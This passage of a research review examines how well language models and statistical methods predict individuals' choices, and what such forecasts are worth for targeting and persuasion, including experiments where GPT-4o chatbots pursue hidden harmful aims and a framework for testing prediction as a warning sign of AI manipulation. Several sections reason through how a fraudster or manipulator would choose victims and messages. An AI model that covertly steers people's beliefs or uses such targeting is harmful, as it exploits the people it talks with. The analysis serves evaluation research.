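| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60.4% | 69.4% | 72.8% | 12.4 points |

Accuracy rose by 6 points between the models when they were given the full records, and by 4.2 points when they were given only demographics. Most of the progress therefore seems to come from better predictions of what people in a given demographic group tend to say. GPT-4o with only demographics was less accurate than always giving the most common answer, so it could improve without learning anything about individuals.

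Huang and colleagues' results are also uneven. Accuracy on the personality questions rose from 46.4 percent with GPT-4.1 to 48.0 percent with the much newer GPT-5.6 Sol, but the error in predicting a player's next move grew from 18.1 to 22.0 points. One possible reason is the training that turns a raw language model into a helpful assistant. Kinzinger and Hartmann cite a 2026 study by Binz and colleagues in which this training made models behave less like humans.

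Fine-tuning has improved individual predictions more in some studies. When Park and colleagues fine-tuned the open model Qwen3.5-27B, its accuracy with interviews and surveys rose from 69.0 percent to 75.2 percent. The same model fine-tuned with demographics alone reached only 62.2 percent, so most of the advantage must come from learning how to use the personal records rather than learning how common each answer was.

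This kind of prediction is possible without a language model. Park and colleagues also trained decision trees, a conventional statistical method, on other participants' demographics and survey answers. The trees were right 72.6 percent of the time, almost exactly as often as Claude Opus 5.5 with surveys and interviews. Unlike the trees, the language model can predict a person's answer to a question without data on how other people answered it. A forecaster who has thousands of past customers' decisions about the same loan offer may not need a model that answers as a particular customer.

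Chiron is an attempt to make fine-tuning work more generally. Ye and colleagues trained it to predict individuals' answers using about 190,000 records, with more than a million answers and choices from 25 areas. In one task, the model sees a person's views on family and work and predicts how justifiable the person finds cheating on taxes. In another, it sees habits someone mentioned on a blog and predicts which weekend activity the person prefers. Chiron's mean accuracy was 0.504, against 0.393 to 0.418 for the general-purpose models. Unlike Park and colleagues' demographic comparison, these scores don't show how much of the lead comes from knowing which answers are common. Chiron also did better in areas left out of its prediction training, where it could not have learned the common answers from examples.

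Huang and colleagues fine-tuned two open models on nearly 650,000 examples. Predictions about populations improved by 46 to 63 percent, but predictions about individuals improved by only 4 to 12 percent. Their explanation is that a model can learn the overall pattern of answers without learning what sets one person apart.

On survey questions like those in a person's record, twins already match people's answers almost as well as people match their own when asked again. In Park and colleagues' study, the gap after fine-tuning was 4.3 points, though a perfect forecaster might beat test-retest agreement. There is much less evidence of progress on unfamiliar choices. The four areas left out of Chiron's prediction training were all psychological questionnaires, which are far more similar to the questionnaires it trained on than to an official's decision about a first bribe.

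## Predicting real decisions from records of past behaviour

Digital twins mostly answer questionnaires on behalf of people who have described themselves at length. A forecaster can also work from a record of what someone has done, sometimes without a language model.

### Guessing machines

In the 1950s, two engineers at Bell Laboratories, David Hagelbarger and Claude Shannon, each built a machine to play a penny-matching game against their colleagues. Each round, the player and the machine secretly pick heads or tails, and the machine wins if the picks match. A player who picks at random will break even in the long run, but most people fall into patterns. The abstract of Hagelbarger's paper, *SEER, A SEquence Extrapolating Robot* (1956), suggests that a machine that could adjust to people's changing needs might be valuable to telephone companies, which served many people.

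*On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines* (Breazu, Volovici and colleagues, 2020) describes how Shannon's machine predicts a player's next pick. The machine distinguishes eight situations, based on whether the player won the round before last, whether they then switched or repeated their pick, and whether they won the last round. For each situation, it stores what the player did the last two times it came up. If the player switched both times, the machine predicts another switch, and if they repeated their pick both times, it predicts another repeat. Otherwise it picks at random.

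Hagelbarger's machine used a similar set of situations but kept a running count for each one, capped at three in either direction so that old rounds soon stopped mattering. It won 5,218 of 9,795 rounds (53.3 percent), according to *Beating humans in a penny-matching game* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2019). Luck could hardly explain even this small margin over so many rounds. When the engineers connected the two machines, Shannon's simpler one won by about 55 to 45.

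A short program can make the same kind of prediction by counting what followed the same recent sequence. Suppose someone who is trying to be unpredictable types these keys:

f d d f d f f d f d d f

Each key appears six times, so the base rate doesn't favour either. The last two presses were d and f. That pair has come up three times before, followed by d, f and d, so the program predicts d. The last three presses, d d f, have come up only once before, and the next key was again d. Longer sequences are more specific but recur less often. Breazu and colleagues' own program uses the longest sequence for which the counts of d and f as the next key aren't tied.

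An even simpler rule, always predicting a change of key, would have been right 73 percent of the time, because the typist changed keys 8 times out of a possible 11.

In *PHYS771 Lecture 18*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes a program he wrote for a class at Berkeley to predict which of these two keys a person would press next. It was right 70 to 80 percent of the time, and even Aaronson couldn't beat it. One student held it to exactly 50 percent and explained that he "just used his free will". Most people switch keys too often when they try to be random, so part of the program's success came from a habit that people share.

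People are harder to predict when being predictable puts them at a disadvantage. *Challenging local realism with human choices* (2018), which used an online guessing game to collect random choices for physics experiments, cites evidence that people produce better random sequences in competitive games. This may partly explain why Hagelbarger's machine had a smaller edge than Aaronson's program. Tian and colleagues' program beat 27 of 30 volunteers in games of 150 rounds, but a small advantage per round is enough for that result. Over 150 rounds, a program that wins just under 56 percent of rounds would beat about nine players in ten.

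### Bets on a prediction market

On Polymarket, an online prediction market, people bet on questions such as whether the US Federal Reserve will cut interest rates. They buy shares in "yes" or "no", and each share pays a dollar if that answer proves right. The trades are public, but they appear under pseudonymous accounts called wallets. Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), a team at Salesforce, used these records to build a benchmark called BehaviorBench. (It shares only its name with Huang and colleagues' benchmark.)

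The Salesforce benchmark follows 2,000 wallets and tests whether models can predict if a wallet will end up holding mainly "yes" or "no" shares in a given market. It also tests whether they can predict if the wallet's next transaction will be a purchase or a sale, and how large it will be. The researchers ordered each wallet's record by time and tested the models on the latest part, for a total of 22,204 final positions and 59,560 trades.

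Each model made predictions under four conditions. In the baseline, it received only the market or transaction in question. The second condition added the wallet's recent actions. The third replaced those actions with a written profile of the wallet, covering its favourite topics, decision style and consistency. The fourth used examples from other wallets that had behaved similarly. The table gives the baseline and the scores of GPT-5.4, the OpenAI model that did best of the 11 tested.

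| What the model saw | Final position correct | Buy or sell correct |
|---|---|---|
| No history | 53.1% | 52.9% |
| The wallet's recent actions | 70.8% | 75.4% |
| A profile of the wallet | 73.2% | 69.1% |
| Examples from similar wallets | 71.0% | 68.9% |

History raised accuracy by 20 points for final positions and by more than 22 points for trades. A profile worked best for final positions, which depend on fairly stable views, but it left out the sequence of recent actions needed to predict the next trade. In a smaller experiment with 100 wallets, a modest amount of history gave most of the improvement for final positions, while predictions of trades kept improving with more history. Trades were easier to predict for wallets that traded often within each market.

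The models used information about the particular wallet, since accuracy fell when the researchers substituted an unrelated wallet's profile. But GPT-5.4 came within about 2 points of its best score on final positions when it saw only what similar wallets had done. This was still a form of personalisation, because the researchers had used the target wallet's record to find those examples. The examples could also show which side other people were taking in the same market, though, which is closer to a base rate than to knowledge of one person.

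History also improved predictions of the amount traded. The median error fell from 31.8 without history to 9.6 when GPT-5.4 had the wallet's recent actions. Gemma 3 12B, a much smaller open model from Google, had a slightly lower error of 8.3.

### Whether a simple rule would do as well

The baseline of about 53 percent is weak, since a coin toss would be right half the time. Yang and colleagues don't report the accuracy of always giving the more common answer, or of predicting that a wallet will repeat its last action.

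Either rule might do well on trades. Traders normally have to buy shares before they can sell them, and they can hold those shares until the payout, so purchases probably outnumber sales. *Beyond Profit Rankings* (2026) studied highly profitable Polymarket wallets and found that 55.3 percent of their recorded actions added to an existing position, while about 27 percent were transfers and redemptions, which are not trades. If both figures are shares of the same total, at least 76 percent of those wallets' trades were purchases. Always guessing "buy" would then have been right about as often for them as GPT-5.4 was in the Salesforce test. GPT-5.4's 75.4 percent is therefore hard to interpret without a simple rule's score on the same wallets, though this doesn't show that GPT-5.4 lacked skill, because the profitable wallets are not the same 2,000 used in the Salesforce test.

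### Whether the wallets are people

One person can own several wallets, several people can share one, and a program can run one without a person deciding on each trade. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and removed wallets with sudden bursts of activity. They also used no data after December 2025, because trading rose sharply in January 2026, plausibly through automation.

Bitquery's *How much of Polymarket is bots?* (2026), a count by a company that sells blockchain data, looked for wallets that had placed orders in all 24 hours of at least one day, typically less than a minute apart. About 0.5 percent of wallets fit this pattern between September 2025 and August 2026, but they placed 63 percent of all trades. A typical wallet in this group traded in 2,925 markets. The wallets in Salesforce's test of final positions had traded in at most 500 markets, so the busiest bots are probably missing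 from it, but slower ones could easily have passed the filters.

Some wallets also trade only to make the market look busy, which is called wash trading. *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading* (Sirolly, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found activity consistent with it in 14 percent of the 1.26 million wallets that had used Polymarket by October 2025. The method looks for wallets that almost always close the positions they open and that trade mostly with others doing the same. If wallets like these remained in the Salesforce data, they would make trades easier to predict without showing anything about how a person decides.

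### Games played for money

Bets on Polymarket involve real money, and earlier bets seem to help predict later ones. Park and colleagues got a different result when they tried to predict choices about money from what people had said about themselves. Their participants played five games with real stakes, including the dictator game, in which one player decides how to split a sum with another.

Park and colleagues report that digital twins given only demographics had an average error of 0.27, while twins given the two-hour interview and the answers to a long survey had an error of 0.29. The extra information did not reduce the error, but there was little room for improvement, because people's own choices differed by 0.21 on average when they played again two weeks later. The twins also came closer than real people did to the choices that would earn the most money, and the extra information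 did not reliably correct this.

The most likely explanation is that the twins had no data from earlier games. In Huang and colleagues' benchmark, models predicted a player's next move better from earlier rounds of the same game than from other games. Someone's account of their life and politics may be of little use in predicting how they would split ten dollars with a stranger.

Yeh, Cadigan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpolative Decoding*, tried to infer a player's character from the moves themselves. They write two descriptions of opposite characters, such as an honest person and a dishonest one, and have a language model calculate the probability of each possible next word under both. In the simplest version, they blend the two:

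blended probability = λ × probability under A + (1 − λ) × probability under B

The researchers then search for the value of λ, between 0 and 1, that makes the player's actual moves most likely. The method needs no interview, but they describe their results with individual players as preliminary.

### Shopping sessions

Online shops record people's choices in more detail than betting markets do. *OPeRA* (2025) provides a test set of 527 shopping sessions, with about 11 actions in each. A model has to predict a shopper's next action from their profile, the pages they visited, their earlier actions and the reasons they gave for those actions.

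Clicks on reviews were the most common kind, at 20.8 percent, and purchases made up 6.4 percent. Always guessing the most common answer would therefore be right about a fifth of the time when predicting the kind of click that comes next, but almost 94 percent of the time when predicting only whether that click is a purchase.

*Organizing LLM Inference for Aggregate Predictions from Behavioral Data* (Gupta and Kamble, 2026) includes the kind of simple comparison that the Salesforce benchmark lacks. Gupta and Kamble gave five language models browsing records from two shopping datasets and had them rank 1,000 products in each by how often a visit led to a purchase. For one dataset, the models also ranked products by how often visitors added them to their cart. The language models' rankings were useful, but conventional models trained on thousands of other products did better on all three tasks.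 On the cart task, a single number from the browsing records ranked the products better than any of the language models, which shows that a language model can lose to a very simple rule even with rich behavioural data. These forecasts were about groups of shoppers, so they don't show how well the models could predict one shopper's choice.

### Judges and foreign leaders

Judges and political leaders leave long public records, and many people would gain from predicting their decisions. US Supreme Court justices are the easiest to study because each votes on dozens of cases a year, nearly always to uphold or reverse a lower court's ruling.

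*The Supreme Court Forecasting Project* (Ruger, Kim and colleagues, 2004) built a separate statistical model for each of the nine justices, using six simple facts about a case, such as its subject and the court it came from. The models correctly predicted 75 percent of case outcomes in the term that began in 2002, compared with 59 percent for a group of legal experts. But they were about as accurate as the experts on individual justices' votes, at 67 percent to the experts' 68. The models' advantage in predicting outcomes came largely from the justices near the ideological centre, whose votes often decide a case.

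*A general approach for predicting the behavior of the Supreme Court of the United States* (Katz, Bommarito and Blackman, 2017) applied one method to nearly two centuries of cases. The method correctly predicted 71.9 percent of the justices' votes, using only information available before each decision. The Court reverses most of the rulings it agrees to review, so simple guesses also do well, and over the past century the method beat such a baseline by only about 5 percentage points.

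There is much less evidence about foreign leaders. The New York Times reported in January 2025 that the CIA had built a chatbot that lets analysts question virtual versions of presidents and prime ministers, but the article did not include any measure of how often a simulated leader's answers matched what the real one went on to do. A chatbot trained on a president's speeches could sound convincing and still be wrong about whether the president would accept a ceasefire. Leaders often speak for effect, and in the cooperation games of *Words or Deeds?*, language models gave people's statements too much weight relative to their past actions.

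### Which decisions a record can predict

Forecasters, like recommender systems, do best when a person has made the same kind of choice often and recently. Someone typing random keys makes such a choice every second, and an active trader may make several in a day. Even then, some of the accuracy comes from habits that most people share, and simple rules may capture much of the rest.

High-stakes decisions can be predictable when the person has made many similar ones. A justice's vote can change the law for a whole country, yet statistical models predict it about as well as experts do, because the justice has cast hundreds of votes in the same form. There is no such record for a first bribe or a decision to go to war. The results of Park and colleagues' games suggest that a detailed account of the person doesn't make up for the missing record, though splitting a small sum with a stranger is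 a poor substitute for either decision. A direct test would need many such decisions by people whose records the researchers already held, so the claim that rare, important choices are hard to predict is mostly an inference.

A fraudster who has a company's payment records could probably predict which day its accountant will pay the regular suppliers. Those records would be far less useful for predicting whether the accountant would send a large sum to a new account if someone claiming to be the chief executive phoned to ask for it.

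## From predicting a choice to changing it

A fraudster who wants a particular accountant to pay into a new account needs to know which story that accountant would believe. A fraudster with only one story needs to know which accountant would believe it. Both questions are about the effect of a message on a person:

effect = probability of the choice with the message − probability of the choice without it

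Suppose a shop can send one discount code, either to Rosa or to Tom. Rosa has a 0.9 probability of buying whether or not she gets the code, so the code's effect on her is zero. Tom's probability of buying is 0.4 without the code and 0.6 with it, so the effect on him is 20 percentage points.

A forecaster who knows these probabilities will be right about Rosa 90 percent of the time and about Tom 60 percent of the time, whether or not the shop sends them the code. The forecast is more accurate for Rosa, the customer the shop can't influence. A shop that judged the code by how many recipients went on to buy would wrongly conclude that it works better on Rosa, because she is more likely than Tom to buy after receiving it.

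The shop can't observe the effect on Tom himself, but it can send the code to a random part of its customers and compare people with similar records:

estimated effect for people with record x = share choosing A among those who got the message − share choosing A among those who didn't

A model can learn to predict choices from old records alone. Estimating effects this way takes an experiment.

### Choosing whom to contact

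Companies that sell subscriptions often send retention offers to the customers most likely to leave. In *Retention Futility* (2018), the marketing professor Eva Ascarza compared this policy with sending offers to the customers whose behaviour the offer was most likely to change. She simulated both policies with field data from a mobile phone company and a membership organisation, according to Grewal's *Ascarza's "Retention Futility"* (2019). In both cases, choosing people by the offer's predicted effect kept more customers than choosing them by their risk of leaving.

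Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023) describe a similar comparison more fully in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*. In 2017 the City University of New York sent extra emails and texts to a random half of 25,167 community college students who had not yet renewed their applications for financial aid. Some messages said that many people finish the form within half an hour, and others warned students that they could lose money. The reminders raised the share who applied by the priority deadline from 37 to 43 percent.

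The researchers then used the results to estimate what would have happened if the university had reminded only half of the students, chosen in various ways.

| Which half gets the reminders | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|
| Students least likely to apply without a reminder | less than a third |
| A random half | half |
| Students with the largest effects, as estimated by a flexible machine-learning method | 68% |
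| Students with the largest effects, as estimated by a simple formula from their chance of applying | 75% |

Reminding the students who seemed to need it most worked less well than reminding students picked at random. Athey and colleagues think that a text message was unlikely to persuade students who were unlikely to apply, and that the reminders worked best on students who were already close to applying.

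But the best policy in the table did use a prediction of each student's choice. Its formula assumes that a reminder multiplies every student's odds of applying by the same factor. If that factor is 1.3, a 5 percent chance of applying rises to 6.4 percent, a 50 percent chance to 56.5 percent, and a 95 percent chance to 96.1 percent. The students in the middle gain most, so a model that identifies them also predicts who will respond most to the reminder.

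Choice prediction can therefore be valuable to someone who wants to influence people, if they know how a message's effect varies with a person's chance of acting without it. The university could have guessed that the least likely applicants would gain most, and only the experiment showed that this was wrong. Other messages could follow a different pattern, since a weak reminder helps people who already mean to apply, but a fraudster's story has to work on people who have no intention of paying.

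The information that predicts a choice can also differ from the information that predicts the effect of trying to change it. *From Prediction to Incrementality* (2026) describes a commercial system that chooses whom to target by estimated effect. When its developers removed one set of data about users, the system predicted what users would do less accurately. Its ranking of users by effect improved in the basic version of the model but became slightly worse in a version that also tried out some choices to learn from them. The developers think these data help predict what people will do but not how a message will change it.

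### What a forecast is worth to a manipulator

A manipulator who has picked a target must then choose a message. How much forecasts help with that choice depends on how many messages are available, how much their effects on the target differ, and how accurately the forecasts predict those differences.

Let K be the number of messages, s the standard deviation of their effects on the person, and r the correlation between the forecast effects and the true ones. If a message's forecast is one standard deviation above average, its true effect is on average only r standard deviations above average, which is r × s percentage points. The highest of K forecasts will be more than one standard deviation above average if K is large. Call the expected distance M(K). It is 0.56 for two messages, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. So the gain from using the message with the best forecast, instead of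 a random one, is

gain ≈ r × s × M(K)

With ten messages, effects that vary by 3 points and a correlation of 0.2, the gain is 0.2 × 3 × 1.54, or about 0.9 percentage points. The next table keeps s at 3 and varies the number of messages and the correlation.

| Messages | r = 0.2 | r = 0.45 | Perfect forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 points | 0.8 points | 1.7 points |
| 10 | 0.9 points | 2.1 points | 4.6 points |
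| 100 | 1.5 points | 3.4 points | 7.5 points |

A gain of 0.9 percentage points means 9,000 extra choices among a million people. For one accountant, it raises the chance of paying from 10 percent to 10.9 percent. Better forecasts raise the gain in proportion, but writing ten times as many messages raises it by only about 60 percent. This difference matters because a language model can write a hundred messages almost as easily as ten.

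The formula assumes that effects and forecasts follow bell curves and that the forecasts for different messages are independent, so ten rewordings of one letter would count as fewer than ten messages. The correlation also has to hold across messages for the same person. A model might correctly predict that Tom responds to discounts more than Rosa does but fail to predict which of ten discount offers would suit him. It then wouldn't help the shop choose an offer for him.

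The values of r and s are illustrative. In the South African loan mailing, putting a woman's photograph on the letter instead of a man's changed applications by only 0.6 points, so a spread of 3 points is probably high for letters. With a spread of 0.5 points, the gain from ten messages is 0.15 points. A correlation of 0.2 is close to what the Columbia digital twins achieved. But they predicted survey answers, and the correlation was across people, so it is only a loose guide to how well a model could forecast effects.

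A random message is also a weak baseline, because most campaigns can test their messages on a sample of people and send everyone the winner. Suppose half of the variance in effects arises because some messages work better for everybody, and the other half because different messages suit different people. Sending everyone the best of ten messages then gains about 3.3 points over a random choice. Adding individual forecasts that correlate at 0.2 with the personal half gains only about 0.06 points more, or one more success in roughly 1,500 people, because a weak forecast about one person seldom justifies replacing the message that works best overall. Even perfect knowledge of the personal half would add only about 1.4 points.

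Someone planning a single approach to a government minister can't run such a test, since there is no large group of similar ministers to practise on. It is more realistic to compare the individual forecast with a random message or with the manipulator's own judgement. Individual forecasts may therefore add most in rare, high-stakes cases, where researchers know least about the forecasts' accuracy.

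### Forecasting how a conversation will change a belief

*The Hidden Puppet Master* is the most direct test of predicting how people respond in conversations. Its dataset, PUPPET, covers 1,035 people in the United States and Britain. Each person picked an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and filled in a questionnaire about their background, values and personality. They then rated how much they agreed with a related statement, from 0 to 100. For the investing question, the statement was that putting in more money is generally beneficial, even at high risk.

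People then discussed the question with GPT-4o for five to ten rounds. The researchers randomly gave the chatbot a harmful hidden aim (such as encouraging unnecessary spending), a benign hidden aim or no hidden aim. They also varied whether the chatbot could use the person's profile. Afterwards, each person rated the statement again, and ratings rose by 3.3 points on average.

Four language models were tested on predicting the second rating from the statement, the first rating and the whole conversation. One version of the test also included the person's demographics and personality scores.

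| Model | Correlation without profile | Correlation with profile | Average change predicted without profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.45 | 2.0 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 0.43 | 6.1 points |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.41 | 0.41 | 5.5 points |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 3.2 points |

Profiles clearly helped only DeepSeek. The paper's abstract says that models systematically underestimate how far people's beliefs move, but Llama and Gemini overestimated it.

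Correlations of 0.38 to 0.46 show that the models had real skill at ranking people by how much they changed, but their forecasts for any one person were poor. Predicting the average change for everyone would give a typical error of about 22 points, the standard deviation of the changes. By the same measure, the models' typical errors without profiles were between 20.0 and 21.9 points.

Some of the skill may also come from the first rating. Someone who starts at 98 can hardly move up, and people who give extreme ratings often give milder ones when asked again, whatever the chatbot did in between. A rule that used only the first rating would be a useful comparison.

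More importantly, the models made these forecasts after reading the conversation, including everything the person wrote in reply to the chatbot. Someone who writes "I hadn't thought of that" has already revealed much of the answer. A manipulator choosing an opening message has no such replies, so the PUPPET correlations shouldn't be used as r in the selection formula. They are more relevant to a manipulator in the middle of a conversation, who could use the victim's replies to judge whether an argument is working and switch if it isn't.

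*The Hidden Puppet Master* also had GPT-4o score the same conversations for manipulation and persuasion, using prompts from earlier research. Only its general rating of how persuasive a conversation was correlated with how far people's beliefs moved, and that correlation was just 0.14. Spotting a manipulative tactic and predicting whether it will work seem to be largely separate skills, at least for GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

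### Twins that rate messages

Another way to forecast a person's response before sending a message is to ask a digital twin what the person would think of it. In *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness Using Large Language Model-Based Digital Twins*, Han, Devkota and colleagues (2026) tried this with 301 American smokers aged 18 to 30 who were trying to quit or planning to. Each smoker had rated ten text messages on a five-point scale for content quality, help with cravings and help with quitting. Some messages suggested distractions from a craving, and others encouraged smokers to accept it without judging themselves.

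The twins received a smoker's profile and seven of the ratings, and predicted the other three. The best twins predicted the exact rating 45 to 49 percent of the time, depending on the question. Language models without the smoker's own ratings reached at most 39 percent, and conventional statistical models that used only the smokers' characteristics reached 38 percent.

Most of this advantage could come from knowing how generously each smoker rates messages. If a woman gave six of seven messages the top rating, it is sensible to predict the top rating for the next three, whatever they contain. That prediction would often be right, but it would be the same for every message, so it couldn't help anyone choose between them. Han and colleagues' other models did not have the seven ratings, so comparing the twins with them can't separate knowledge of a smoker's rating habits from knowledge of which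 messages suit her. Comparing the twins with a rule that always predicts each smoker's usual rating would separate the two.

A smoker may also rate a message as helpful and keep smoking, although Han and colleagues cite research that links people's ratings of such messages to later changes in beliefs, intentions and even smoking. A fraudster's message has to work on people who would not rate it as helpful if they understood it.

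*AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026), a study of how to build digital twins from interviews, says that little is known about how well twins predict responses to new advertisements and claims.

### Tests on real customers

One of the largest tests of whether a person's records can be used to change their choices took place at a bank. Nordqvist (2026), in *A bank tested AI customer twins for marketing*, describes a working paper published in September by researchers at the consultancy Oliver Wyman and Columbia Business School. The working paper reports two field experiments with about 330,000 customers in total. One offered a credit card, and the other invited people to have their wages paid into the bank. The bank's existing models helped choose the customers. In the new process, digital twins built from account and spending data also helped choose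 how to present the offer.

The new process led 6 percent more customers to take the card and 25 percent more to move their wages than the bank's usual messages did. These are relative changes. If 2 percent of customers would normally accept each offer, the increases would be 0.12 and 0.5 percentage points. The result for the card was only marginally significant.

The customers in the new process also received a greater variety of messages, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from the twins. The bank could have separated the two effects by sending a third group the same varied messages in a random order. Oliver Wyman funded the research and employs the first 12 of its authors, so it has an interest in a positive result. Even so, the study provides evidence about real financial decisions, which most research on digital twins lacks.

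A test at iFood, a Brazilian food delivery company, better isolates the effect of the forecasts. *LCM-Promo* (2026) describes a language model that predicts how customers will respond to discounts. For a month, iFood used the model's forecasts to allocate discounts to a random 10 percent of its lapsed users and used an older forecasting method for the rest. Both groups had the same budget limit and the same procedure for turning forecasts into discounts. Orders were 1 percent higher with the model than with the older method, and discounts cost 6 percent less. However, the forecasts were for groups of users, sorted by features such as city and how recently they had been active, so the test doesn't show that the model could predict how one person would respond.

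*PRAGMA* (2026) comes closer to the example of the lender and the woman who might want a loan. It describes a model that the financial company Revolut trained on records of its users' activity. One of its tasks is to choose which message will bring back people who started a credit application and abandoned it. The model's score for ranking users by effect was 163.7 percent higher than that of Revolut's earlier method. That figure is relative, so if the earlier method was barely better than random, the new one may still be weak.

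Forecasts of a message's effects also become less reliable the more it differs from messages the sender has already tried. Salvador (2026), in *AI marketing needs customer evidence and human judgement, researchers say*, describes a method that predicts the effects of new AI-written marketing emails from 3.3 million observations in 34 earlier campaigns. When an email differs too much from the old ones, the method recommends testing it on real customers instead of relying on the forecast. Someone attempting an unusual fraud would have the same problem but no legitimate way to run such a test.

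### Trials of tailored persuasion

Other research doesn't forecast choices but tests whether tailored messages persuade better than other messages. The best-known early study, *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017), reports on advertising campaigns that reached more than 3.5 million Facebook users, whose personality was inferred from the pages they liked. One campaign advertised beauty products with lively party scenes for extraverts and quieter images for introverts. Advertisements matched to their audience drew up to 40 percent more clicks and up to 50 percent more purchases than mismatched or untailored ones. Clicks on such advertisements are rare, though. If 3 people in 1,000 would normally click, 40 percent more means about one extra click per 1,000 people.

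In 2018 Eckles, Gordon and Johnson objected that these campaigns were not randomised experiments. An advertiser on Facebook picks an audience, but Facebook's software selects which members of that audience see the advertisement, favouring those predicted to respond. The people who saw the matched advertisement may therefore have differed from those who saw the mismatched one, and that difference may account for some of the gain. Matz and her colleagues replied that the software was very unlikely to explain their results. They may be right, but the study can't settle the question because the researchers didn't control who saw which advertisement.

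Tailored messages also did better in other field trials. Matz later worked with SaverLife, an American charity with a savings app, on a trial with people who had less than $100 in savings. Fortune (2023) reports that those who received emails matched to their personality were more successful at saving another $100 within a month than those who received generic emails or none. Agreeable people, for instance, read that savings would protect their loved ones. *Personalized AI video ads drew more clicks in a WhatsApp experiment* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a trial with over 21,000 customers of an Indian online shop. AI-generated personalised videos drew more clicks than a generic video or personalised images, but the trial did not establish that they increased sales.

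The tailoring need not involve personality. Knowledge at Wharton describes a trial of savings reminders in which receiving any reminder raised the chance of making a one-off deposit in a given month by about 0.05 percentage points. The best approach was a weekly email that prompted customers who had not saved that week and congratulated those who had. It made them about 1.3 percent more likely to make a deposit than customers who got no emails, so even this changed very few people's behaviour. The only fact it needed about each customer was whether they had saved that week, which the bank already knew.

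Trials with language models have mostly measured opinions. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), Matz, Teeny and colleagues had ChatGPT write advertisements and political appeals to suit different personality traits, ideologies or moral values. Across studies with 1,788 people in total, tailored messages did better than untailored ones, though much of the evidence was people's own ratings of how persuasive the messages were.

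In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, from the same year, Hackenburg and Margetts instead found that GPT-4's messages persuaded people but were no more persuasive when tailored to the reader. They gave GPT-4 people's demographic and political details, and it wrote each person a message of about 200 words on a policy issue such as digital privacy or renewable energy. Among 8,587 people, the tailored messages moved opinion by about 5 percentage points and the untailored ones by about 6, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

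*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict this. 900 people debated an assigned topic online with either another person or GPT-4, and some opponents received basic facts about the person they were debating, such as age, education and politics. When GPT-4 had these facts, people's odds of agreeing more with their opponent after the debate were 81 percent higher than when they debated a human who didn't have them. Without the facts, GPT-4 had no clear advantage over humans. But the 81 percent combines the effect of having the facts with the effect of debating an AI.

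*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trial, which tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with almost 77,000 people. Personalisation added less than one percentage point to the change in opinion. Training a model to be persuasive and telling it to use persuasive methods, such as filling its replies with facts, had a much larger effect. A manipulator with limited time would do better to improve its arguments in general than to collect information about each target.

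### Why the results differ

Trials differ in what they compare tailored messages with. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) tested donation appeals, some written by people and some by language models. The appeals were either generic, tailored to the reader or tailored to somebody else. The wrongly tailored appeals did worst in both of its studies. Correctly tailored appeals raised more than generic ones only in the second study. A trial that compared only correctly and wrongly tailored appeals would have found a benefit from tailoring both times, even though part of the difference came from the harm done by a bad match.

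Anyone who has to infer a target's traits runs a serious risk of tailoring the message to the wrong ones. Chiron's estimates would put people in the correct half of a trait's distribution only about 63 percent of the time. Suppose a message that suits the correct half gains one point over a generic message, and a message that suits the wrong half loses one point. The average gain is then 0.63 − 0.37, or 0.26 points, about a quarter of the one point a trial would find if its participants had filled in a personality questionnaire first.

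The measures also differ. People may call a message persuasive, or click on it, without changing their minds, so higher ratings and extra clicks are weaker evidence of influence than a change in opinion. A change in opinion is weaker evidence than a deposit or a donation.

It has also become harder for a personalized message to outperform a generic one. If a language model can write an argument that works on nearly everyone, the best message for one person will often be the best message for the whole population, so personal data adds little in the selection formula. Conversation reduces the advantage of personal data further, since a chatbot without a profile can still respond to the objections a person raises. *The Hidden Puppet Master* cites a 2025 study by Sabour and colleagues in which chatbots with a hidden aim steered people towards harmful financial and emotional choices nearly as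 effectively without explicit psychological strategies as with them.

Small trials are also too noisy to detect benefits of this size. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) separately varies whether an AI adviser adapts its style to a person's personality and whether it adapts its arguments to their background and values, two kinds of tailoring that other trials often combine. The design is sensible, but each of its four groups has only 60 people. If outcomes varied as much as the belief changes in PUPPET, the difference between two such groups would have a standard error of 4 points. For a gain of one point to be twice its standard error, each group would need nearly 4,000 people. When a small trial finds a clear benefit, its estimate is likely too high, because only a large difference would have stood out from the noise.

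On the whole, the large randomised trials suggest that tailoring a political message to someone's demographics or stated views adds about a point or less. This fits the selection formula, although the trials did not measure how well the models could forecast effects. The evidence for tailoring to a person's recent behaviour is better, but it comes mostly from companies and from comparisons in which other things also changed.

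Nearly all of these trials tested one message or one conversation, but *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) had 992 people ask language models for advice every day for five days. People whose model remembered earlier conversations or had their survey answers sought advice and shared information differently from the others. In an investment scam that lasts for weeks, the fraudster can also adjust each approach based on how the victim responded to the last one. After twenty attempts, the fraudster may know a good deal about what works on this victim, even if the first forecast was no better than a guess.

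## Whether the ability should be tested as a warning sign of manipulation

A fraudster who has weeks to adjust to a victim may not need a good forecast at the start. This weakens the case for treating choice prediction as a warning sign of manipulation, which depends on four premises:

1. Manipulating a chosen person well requires predicting how that person will respond.
2. Models learn to make such predictions before they learn to manipulate people well, or at the same time.
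3. Measuring the predictions is safer or cheaper than measuring manipulation.
4. The result would change what a developer does.

If models can manipulate people without predicting their individual choices, a model that scores low on a prediction test could still be dangerous. If models learn to manipulate before they learn to predict, the test's warning comes too late. A developer that would release the model regardless of its score has no reason to run the test.

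### Does manipulating someone require predicting them?

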